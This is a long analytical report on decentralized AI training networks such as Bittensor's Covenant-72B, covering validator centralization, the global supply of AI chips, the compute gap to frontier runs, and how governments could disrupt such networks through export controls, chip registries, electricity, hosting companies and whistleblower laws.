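Every Bitcoin user who keeps a copy of the ledger checks every block, and every BitTorrent downloader checks every piece they receive, so neither network depends on a few checkers whom a government could coerce. In distributed training, checking a peer's work requires a copy of the model and powerful accelerators, so a few specialists do it for everyone.

On Bittensor, the blockchain that hosted Covenant-72B, those specialists are the validators. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), the network has 128 subnets, each devoted to one AI task and with at most 256 participants. Validators score the participants who do the task. Of a subnet's payments, 18% go to its owner, 41% to the validators and 41% to the participants who do the work, so the network spends as much on checking as on the work itself.

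Each validator must deposit tokens, which it can lose by cheating, and the blockchain combines the validators' scores to decide who gets paid. *HadAgent* calls this process "fundamentally subjective", since it records the validators' opinions and cannot prove them right. Gauntlet was even more centralized in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, where the validator with the largest deposit chose which updates everyone would use and supplied the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. The 2025 paper presents this as a simplification that later versions could remove. The Covenant-72B report also describes a single validator choosing the contributors.

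A government that took over this validator could choose the updates itself, bypassing Gauntlet. Other participants might notice, since any peer could read the stored submissions and another validator could score them again. Switching the validator off would do less harm, because the peers hold complete copies of the model and could agree on a replacement validator. A government could also try to buy the position. All the subnets' tokens were worth about $1.4 billion in March 2026, an average of $11 million per subnet, though a large purchase would push up the price.

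Pluralis's Authorizer is more exposed. Avraham and colleagues kept it out of the training traffic, and machines check each other's credentials without contacting it. But the credentials expire, and only the Authorizer can renew them. Its operator can expel a machine by refusing to renew its credentials, and a government that seized the server could expel every machine the same way.

### What became of Covenant AI's place on Bittensor

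Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, after Covenant-72B was finished. Three people held the keys for network upgrades, and in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its moderators' powers and pressuring the company with conspicuous token sales. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of the announcement.

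Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, did not address the accusations in his first public replies. He promised new rules that would tie ownership of a subnet to tokens its team had locked up. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's account. *Teutonic Is Live*, published by TAO Daily, a site that favours Bittensor, accuses Covenant of selling $10 million worth of tokens as it left.

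If Dare is right, one person could cut off the pay of everyone training a model on a subnet, and so could a government with power over that person. Even if he is wrong, a single company's decision to leave was enough to end its training programme there. No one had to seize a machine in either case. The finished model was unaffected, because Covenant AI had published it under an open licence. According to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*, some of Covenant AI's engineers later joined OpenAgents, another decentralized project.

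Steeves rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic and changed how it checks work. Participants no longer send updates for others to combine. Each one takes the current best model, trains it privately and submits a complete new version as a challenger. The evaluator chooses a text only after the submission and runs both versions on it. The challenger wins if its loss is lower by a set margin that chance is very unlikely to explain. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, 203 of 2,163 challengers won, according to *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' page for the final model.

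The page lists an average of 62.3% on 11 tests for this 8.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is eight times as large. The developers acknowledge that nobody has reproduced these results, and they have not documented the training data or any check for test questions in it. The new contest avoids having to judge gradients, but it no longer pools many owners' machines to train one model, since each challenger trains alone. Like Gauntlet, it can miss hidden behaviour, and a winning challenger supplies the whole model instead of a twentieth of one update.

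## How much suitable hardware exists, and who holds it

The size of an open training network is limited by the supply of machines whose owners might join it. Sceptics say this supply is small because frontier training needs scarce, specialized chips. Bitcoin mining also needs specialized chips, and its network recovered from China's mining ban in about six months.

### A mining machine, a gaming card and a server

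The table compares the mining machine from the earlier estimates with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card from 2022, and with the server that each Covenant-72B participant had to provide.

| | Mining machine | Gaming card | Server with eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $3,800 | $1,599 at launch | Over $200,000 for the chips alone |
| Memory available for a model | None to speak of | 24 gigabytes | About 1,440 gigabytes |
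| Power draw | 3 kW | 0.45 kW | About 16 kW with its share of the site |
| World stock, counted in machines of this kind | About 4.8 million | Unknown | About 1.7 million |
| Typical owners | Mining companies and smaller miners | Gamers and small businesses | Cloud and large technology companies |

The mining machine's price is based on the $18.90 per trillion tries per second that Epoch AI used to value Bitcoin's infrastructure. The server's price is a minimum because Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* prices an H100 at $25,000, and the newer B200 costs more. The stock figures express the world's total mining power and AI chips as equivalent numbers of the machines shown, counting one B200 as about 2.3 H100s.

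AI hardware is not much scarcer than mining hardware by number of machines, but the two differ more in memory and price. A miner works on an 80-byte header, while a Covenant-72B node must hold 288 gigabytes of parameters, enough to fill 12 gaming cards without counting the optimizer's data. A single gaming card can therefore only join a run that splits the model, as Pluralis-8B did, or do lighter work such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

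The training method also affects how much it costs to take part. At Cruz's rental prices, a Covenant-72B node would cost about $96,000 for the whole run of roughly 80 days. One of Orion-100B's A100s would cost $2,400 for the same period, which is less than the price of a new mining machine, although Orion was only a test.

### Why specialization doesn't settle the matter

Bitcoin mining machines are more specialized than AI accelerators, which can train a model, run a trained model for users or run scientific software. Bitcoin is resilient despite this, so specialized hardware alone does not make a network fragile.

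Specialization may even have helped Bitcoin in 2021. A Chinese owner whose machine could only mine had to ship it abroad, sell it to another miner, hide it or write it off. The first three kept the machine in the network or brought it back later. An accelerator owner under pressure to leave a decentralized training run can rent the chip to another customer the same day, and the run loses it. Accelerators are easier to redeploy, so their owners have less need to stay with any one network.

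AI hardware also costs far more per kilowatt than mining equipment, which costs about $2,000 per kilowatt based on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI reports that the largest site in its list of key findings, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, or about $32,000 per kilowatt. Long's comparison of Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts with Meta's 0.24 therefore overstates by a factor of about 16 how much AI hardware the same money would buy.

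The second-hand market is smaller too. Smaller miners can still use the used machines that listed companies sell, but older AI chips are less useful to a newcomer because the industry has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023. Together they have about 40% of the computing power of the New Carlisle site. All the Nvidia and Google chips sold in those two years make up about 5% of the world's stock of computing power. Most of them are probably still in service, because AI hardware usually lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

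The amount of hardware also matters more for training than for Bitcoin, which did not have to replace the Chinese machines to keep working. To match the frontier, a training network needs about as much hardware as frontier developers use, and it needs it within a few months, before the frontier advances.

### The world's AI chips

In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100s.

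In December 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100e. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million of those were running by then, assuming that buyers need about three months to install new chips.

By the second quarter of 2026 the stock of AI chips was 2.6 times as large as a year before, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's estimates. Chip companies had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total by mid-2026 was about 31 million. In the third quarter the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to another two million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction,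 and they cover only dedicated AI accelerators from the five largest designers.

A few companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, or five million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia's sales are similarly concentrated. Its four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI reports from Nvidia's disclosures.

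Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their accelerators from cloud companies, and Epoch AI attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last row of the table is calculated from Covenant-72B's limit of 20 contributors per round.

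| User | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
| Covenant-72B, 20 contributors | About 370 |

OpenAI used almost 5,000 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B's contributors, but it split this roughly evenly between research and serving users, and no single training run used all of it.

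### How much is available to outsiders

Advocates can also take some encouragement from these figures. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips that were running, so most were being used for something else. Companies other than the five largest owners held 29% of the stock, or 5.8 million H100e. A network that attracted an eighth of that would have about as much computing power as New Carlisle, the largest single site.

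Hardware that frontier developers don't use may still be busy. Google and Meta run their advertising and recommendation systems on it, and cloud companies rent it to thousands of customers. Epoch AI suggested in December 2025 that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods. But by May 2026 it was describing a tight market, with hourly rental prices for accelerators up about 30% that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of SpaceXAI's first large data centre and part of its second.

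Some capacity does go unused for short periods. Cloud companies sell it at discounts of up to 90%, according to Cruz, on the condition that they can take the machine back at short notice. Macrocosmos plans to use such machines in later versions of Orion. They would suit a training method that tolerates departures, but they would not add any new owners, because a hundred participants who each rent a server from the same cloud company all depend on that company.

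The newest chips have increased their advantage even in inference, the work that divides most easily. Epoch AI modelled a demanding kind of inference, in which each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a context of 262,000. Its speed depends on a chip's memory and connections as well as its arithmetic. The world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. In the model, an Nvidia GB300 can do eight times as much of it as an H200, from the previous generation. In Epoch AI's tests with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If its actual advantage is anywhere near the modelled one, owners of older chips can contribute less to inference than their rated speeds suggest.

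### What gaming cards could add

Epoch AI's stock figure leaves out gaming cards, which far more people own than any other hardware that can train a model. An RTX 4090 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them would add about 330,000 H100e, or 1% of the stock in mid-2026. Matching New Carlisle would take about 2.1 million.

At launch prices, gaming cards cost about $4,800 per H100e, a fifth of the price of an H100. Much of the H100's extra price pays for memory and fast connections between chips, which tightly coupled training needs and a network of strangers would lack. Owners also use their cards to play games for part of the day. The cards' contribution would depend much more on how many owners joined, and for how long, than on how many cards exist.

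### How far behind the decentralized runs are

A rough rule gives the amount of computation in a training run. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training Covenant-72B took about 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest run whose size is publicly known, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

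| Run | Computation (FLOP) | How many times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 |
| Psyche Consilience | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B | 7 × 10^20 | 760,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of a 1,000-fold gap in training compute at the end of 2025 still holds between the best decentralized run, Covenant-72B, and the largest known centralized one, Grok 4. The gap to the actual frontier is probably larger, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one finishing in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Developers have published too little about their recent models to confirm this.

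The gap in speed is also wider than Epoch AI reported. Its December 2025 article gave the network training Covenant-72B an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a site such as Microsoft's in Atlanta. But the run's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP over 80 days average only 7 × 10^16 per second. The higher figure is close to the rated 8-bit speed of 200 B200s, so it may be the hardware's peak speed. Compared with the run's average speed, the Atlanta site is more than 4,000 times faster, and it could do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in less than half an hour.

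### Epoch AI's projection

The case for optimism is that decentralized training runs have been growing faster than frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated a 20-fold annual growth rate from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020 in the computation used by the largest decentralized runs. Frontier runs were growing fivefold a year, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years, though Epoch AI gives five and a half.

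Epoch AI then asked whether decentralized developers could find enough hardware to keep growing, and estimated a ceiling from two older networks. Folding@home, the volunteer protein-simulation project, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. An AI site bought with Bitcoin's $30 billion could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

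These ceilings are about 50 and 5,000 times the size of the largest decentralized runs. Epoch AI concludes that the rapid growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year the runs would reach the lower ceiling in 1.3 years and the higher one in 2.8. Three to six years fits growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast decentralized runs gain on the frontier, so the estimate would be right only if the ceilings rose fivefold a year. If the ceilings stayed where they are, a decentralized run would reach the Bitcoin-sized one in late 2028, when the frontier would be about 16 times higher than that ceiling. This strengthens Epoch AI's doubts that decentralized developers will catch up this decade.

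The 2026 runs also fall short of the trend. Starting from the 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the top of Epoch AI's range, 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about 25 times less compute than that, and it was already under way when Epoch AI wrote. Neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B was an attempt at a record, and a single large run could restore the trend. But a 20-fold annual increase is much easier from a tiny base than from a run that already cost millions of dollars.

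### Are Folding@home and Bitcoin good guides?

Folding@home shows how much computing power volunteers will contribute under favourable conditions. It peaked in the spring of 2020, when people joined to help study the coronavirus, and did not hold that level for 100 days. No government tried to suppress it. Its work split into independent pieces that ordinary home computers could handle, so volunteers didn't need enough memory for a large model or a connection fast enough to synchronize one. For all these reasons, the Folding@home figure overstates the computing power that volunteers would contribute to a decentralized training run that a state opposes.

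In one respect, Folding@home's 2020 peak is too low an estimate of the computing power a distributed network could gather today. Hardware has improved since then, and about 25,000 RTX 4090s would now match that peak, assuming they reach 30% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Folding@home's volunteers were also unpaid, and a network that pays could attract more people.

Bitcoin is the better guide to what payment can do. It has kept its hardware through a ban, but its miners receive 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 164,000 a year, worth about $10 billion at the mid-2026 price of just over $60,000. That covers the electricity and maintains the $30 billion of equipment. Bittensor's subnets could not match it, since all their tokens together were worth only about $1.4 billion in March 2026. A training network would also have to outbid AI companies for its chips, whereas only miners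 want mining machines. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI alone is worth up to one and a half times as much a year as all the new bitcoins.

Bitcoin's $30 billion would also train a smaller model if thousands of strangers spent it, because the 3 × 10^27 FLOP estimate assumes a single efficient site. The sixfold penalty for training 10,000 separate replicas would reduce the useful total to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount used to train Grok 4. Splitting the model across machines avoids that particular penalty, but nobody has tried it at the necessary scale. At the speed of the Pluralis-8B run, completing Grok 4's training computation in 100 days would take about 6,600 networks of the same size, with roughly two million machines in total.

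### If the frontier slows down

The gap could also narrow if frontier developers' growth slows. They have been growing faster than the chip industry that supplies them. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and continue to quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. After five years they would have about 80% of the total, and could then grow only about as fast as the industry unless chip production accelerated enormously.

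Slower growth at the top would give decentralized projects more time to catch up, but in this example the leading companies slow down because they have taken most of the chips, and a network of outsiders would have to grow using what remained. For now, the largest AI data centre also holds a growing share of the world's stock. Its computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, faster than the world's stock has grown.

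## What a hostile government could act on

A few companies hold most of the world's AI chips, so a government that wanted to stop a training network would have few owners to deal with. It could also restrict chip exports or electricity, or act through internet providers, insiders and the companies that host the network's files. Governments have already tried several of these methods against Bitcoin mining or Tor.

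In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that escaping regulation by spreading training over many small sites is feasible, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The institute is a non-profit that favours international limits on AI training. The paper's estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

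The paper also rates how well various countermeasures would work against private groups and against states.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
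| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, since no government has yet used any of these measures against a training network.

### Chip sales and export licences

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, relaxed its policy on exporting certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review. In November BIS (2026) announced a stricter rule on "remote access", which means using the chips in somebody else's data centre from another country.

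Under the rule, in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

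Two of the rule's provisions matter for training at many sites. Its threshold applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers" that share workloads and replicate data, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The nodes of a decentralized run arguably fit that description, although Covenant-72B's 20 contributors together had only about half the threshold. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule's reach depends on where the customer is headquartered, and a network of strangers may have no headquarters.

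Some chips get past export controls. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Controls that only slow deliveries would still hurt a training network, because it has to keep growing. If the world's stock of AI computing power continues to grow 2.6-fold a year, a network that gets no new chips for a year would keep all its machines, but its share of the total would fall by 62%.

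Bitcoin doesn't have this problem, because its ledger would continue at the same pace on existing mining machines if a government stopped manufacturers from supplying new ones. Tor runs on ordinary servers, which no government could ration without also rationing them for the rest of the internet.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each accelerator and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites work as one data centre. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely.

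A remote check of a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel there and back. Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The result can be trusted only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on it.

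Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to show that a chip licensed for Malaysia has ended up in China, but not to identify the building it is in.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out accelerators, to use the tool if they are outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no start date for the requirement. A program on each server sends read-only data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*,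 2026). The tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and on the two newer ones it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia says that it covers more than 100,000 accelerators, which would be less than 1% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 if they were all B200s.

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Asianet Newsable described mandatory location verification, but ZDNet Korea reported that the bill did not compel companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports ZDNet Korea's account, since it lets the Commerce Department choose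 among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits are of little use unless they come at short notice.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

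Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. If the stock of chips keeps growing at its present rate, those from before the deadline would still make up almost two-fifths of it a year later.

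Outside the United States, Malaysia has come closest to a registry. In November its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their accelerator imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

A registry of accelerators would show a government where each chip is and who owns it, but not what it is computing. Tor's public list of relays is in effect a registry, and the relays stay up because most are in countries that tolerate them. An accelerator registry would likewise be most useful to governments that can give orders to the owners. Bitcoin miners are not on any such list, and China failed to find many of the miners in the country after its 2021 ban.

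Scher and Thiergart also propose a hardware limit on the connection between a group of chips and the outside world. Inspectors would slow the connection to a speed that is enough for answering users' questions but too slow for exchanging gradients. A Covenant-72B node moves about 5,000 times as much data as a machine answering questions, so there is a wide range in which to set the limit. The limit would also stop reinforcement learning of the kind used for INTELLECT-2, whose workers kept downloading new copies of the model. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, however, so the limit suits registered data centres much better than thousands of private owners.

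### Electricity and heat

Governments can easily see large power users. A frontier site draws as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. Transformer describes multi-gigawatt data centres as half the size of Manhattan. The New Carlisle site has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, about 3,400 times what Covenant-72B's 20 contributors would have drawn together at 16 kilowatts each. A decentralized run as small as Covenant-72B's does not show up in national electricity statistics, but one approaching the frontier would.

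Bitcoin mining is more exposed to pressure through the electricity supply. It uses more than 14 gigawatts worldwide, and electricity is its main running cost. Power shortages stopped miners in Kazakhstan and Iran without anyone having to find them individually. Miners who stayed in China after the ban relied partly on off-grid electricity.

A government could also raise the price of electricity. At an illustrative six cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt for a year costs about $530. That is about a quarter of the price of mining equipment, which costs about $2,000 per kilowatt, but less than 2% of the price of an AI site, which costs about $32,000 per kilowatt. Doubling the electricity price would drive many miners out of business but would hardly matter to the owner of an accelerator. Tor relays use so little power that neither measure would affect them.

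### Network traffic

Rahman gives traffic monitoring the lowest rating in the table. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees how much data passes and where it goes but cannot read it. Capping everyone's internet speed would hinder training, but Rahman advises against it because of the burden on other users.

Blocking known addresses is more practical. A government can order internet providers to block mining pools or Tor's public relays, and a training network also has addresses that its participants must reach. Covenant-72B's peers all needed Cloudflare's storage, and Pluralis-8B's contributors needed the Authorizer.

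If a government cut its country off from the internet completely, the effect would depend on how the work is divided. Bitcoin miners on both sides could keep mining, and the ledger would split in two. When the connection returned, the side with less accumulated work would lose the blocks it had mined since the split. A full-copy training run could in principle split too, because each side would hold the whole model, and the developers could later keep the better version. A run that splits the model between machines would stop on any side that lacked part of the model. The government would also cut off the rest of its own economy, but some governments accept this for a while, as Iran's did during its shutdowns.

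### Insiders and whistleblowers

Whistleblower programmes rate highly in the table because work spread over many sites needs more people to buy, install and maintain the machines, and any of them might report it. Rahman adds that one country's programme can hardly reach people working for another state, which explains the low rating in that column.

The argument applies to secret projects. Covenant-72B was public from the start, so an informant would have had little to reveal. In an open network, insiders matter more because of the powers they hold. Three people, for example, have the keys to Bittensor's upgrades. The volunteers who run Tor's directory authorities are publicly known, so a government could put pressure on them too. A mining pool's staff know the internet address of every member, though members can change pools.

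Two American bills would encourage people to come forward.

- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines from export-control cases that they help to bring. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. It is not among the measures that Eastland lists for the defence bill.
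- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report legal violations or substantial dangers to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it remained pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

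Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that existing American law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, which leaves out risks that are still legal. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap, because it extends general EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Neither American bill fits decentralized training well. The first concerns smuggled chips, and the second may not cover someone who lends a graphics card to a network, since that person may be neither an employee nor a contractor of an AI company.

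### The companies that host a network

A government can act quickly against a single company. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress questioned the legal basis, a customer sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. The order worked because users could reach the models only through Anthropic and its partners. A similar order could not have recalled Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-2, because anyone can copy their parameters.

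A network that is still training is more vulnerable. Losing Cloudflare's storage, a validator or a subnet's owner can interrupt a run, as Covenant AI's departure showed, and replacing them takes time and agreement. Code is easier to protect, since every participant already has a copy. A government that removed Bitcoin's or Tor's software from its usual website would inconvenience newcomers but would not affect the machines already running it.

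Cloud companies are the most useful hosts for a government to approach. They collect data on their customers' usage, and the governance researchers Transformer interviewed suggest that a government could have providers share this data to catch a customer who splits a run among several of them. Orion-100B ran entirely on rented accelerators in the United States, so a few orders could have ended that run in a day. Tor also depends on hosting companies, and losing OVH alone would break about a third of its circuits. Mining companies usually own their machines, but many rent space and power.

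The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced on 23 July, would go further by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Long's proposed network could not comply, since its main feature is that nobody has the power to shut it down. A government could prosecute its founders, but they would have no way to stop the machines.

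### If half the machines disappear in two months

Suppose a combination of these measures removes half of a network's machines at a steady rate over 60 days, and nobody replaces them. For Bitcoin, the difficulty rule determines what happens. If the losses begin just after an adjustment, the next five adjustment periods go as follows.

| Period | Ends on day | Average time per block | Cut in difficulty at the end |
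|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10.7 minutes | 6% |
| 2 | 31 | 11.6 minutes | 14% |
| 3 | 48 | 12.1 minutes | 17% |
| 4 | 66 | 12.5 minutes | 20% |
| 5 | 81 | 10.7 minutes | 6% |

From day 81, blocks take ten minutes again. If the machines all went offline on the first day instead, blocks would take 20 minutes for four weeks and then return to normal.

Once the difficulty has adjusted, each remaining machine also earns twice as many new bitcoins as before, because the network still pays out the same number per block. Unless the price collapses, this gives owners a strong reason to bring machines back. If the government instead seized the missing half and kept it running, it would have as much computing power as all the other miners together, enough to rewrite recent payments.

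Suppose a training run should last 90 days but completes only 45 days' worth of work in the first 60. The other 45 days' worth takes 90 days at half speed, so the run ends on day 150. How close real methods come to that figure depends on how they divide the work.

| Method | Example | Finishes on day |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, tightly coupled | 1,000 machines, ten-minute restart after each loss | 155 |
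| Full copy on every node | 20 nodes falling to 10 | 134 |
| Model split into stages, many copies of each | 7 stages with about 50 copies | about 150 |
| Model split into stages, few copies of each | 16 stages with 3 copies, as in Orion-100B | 225 |
| Reinforcement learning with outside workers | Central cluster survives | at most 150 |

In the conventional case, 500 separate departures stop training for about three and a half days in total. The same rate of loss would make training impossible on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators if they left one at a time, because one would leave every 1.7 minutes and each restart takes up to ten minutes. In practice one company owns such a cluster, so a government would more likely close all of it with a single order.

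The full-copy run goes at more than half speed because copies drift apart less when there are fewer of them. By Epoch AI's formula, 10 nodes do about 57% as much useful work as 20. The formula comes from experiments with small models, so the advantage may be smaller in a large run.

The long delay in the Orion-like run comes from stages having unequal numbers of machines. Text has to pass through all 16 stages, so the one with the fewest machines sets the speed. When 24 machines remain, at least eight stages have only one each, and the network runs at a third of its original speed. Engineers must also move machines between stages after each loss. If 24 machines vanished at once, at least one stage would probably lose all its copies, and the run would stop. With 50 copies of each stage, the unevenness almost disappears. The remaining machines must also keep up with the averaging, because the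 model gets worse when too many miss it.

As long as the government can't reach the central cluster, the reinforcement-learning run only slows down. If the cluster is lost too, the run ends at once.

The developers could also stop on day 90. In most of these cases they would have used about two-thirds of the planned computation and would still have a model, though a weaker one. If they took the extra 60 days instead, and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, those runs would be about 30% larger by the time the model was finished. A slower ledger makes its users wait longer for a few weeks, whereas a late model may be out of date when it arrives.

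Payment could make the difference larger. When participants leave a Bittensor subnet that pays out a fixed number of tokens, each remaining participant gets more tokens, much as in Bitcoin. But a visible loss of machines could lower the token's value and persuade the others to leave.

### One state acting alone

How much of a network one government can remove depends on which government it is. The United States hosts about a third of Bitcoin mining, and Germany hosts almost a third of Tor's capacity. Either government could cause a disruption like those above, but Bitcoin would recover by itself and Tor would recover with the help of new volunteers.

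No other government has as much power over AI hardware as the United States. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, including chips in other countries, and the new remote-access rule covers foreign companies that use American technology. The United States has little power over a mining machine that has left its territory, but it can still control an American accelerator in Singapore, at least on paper.

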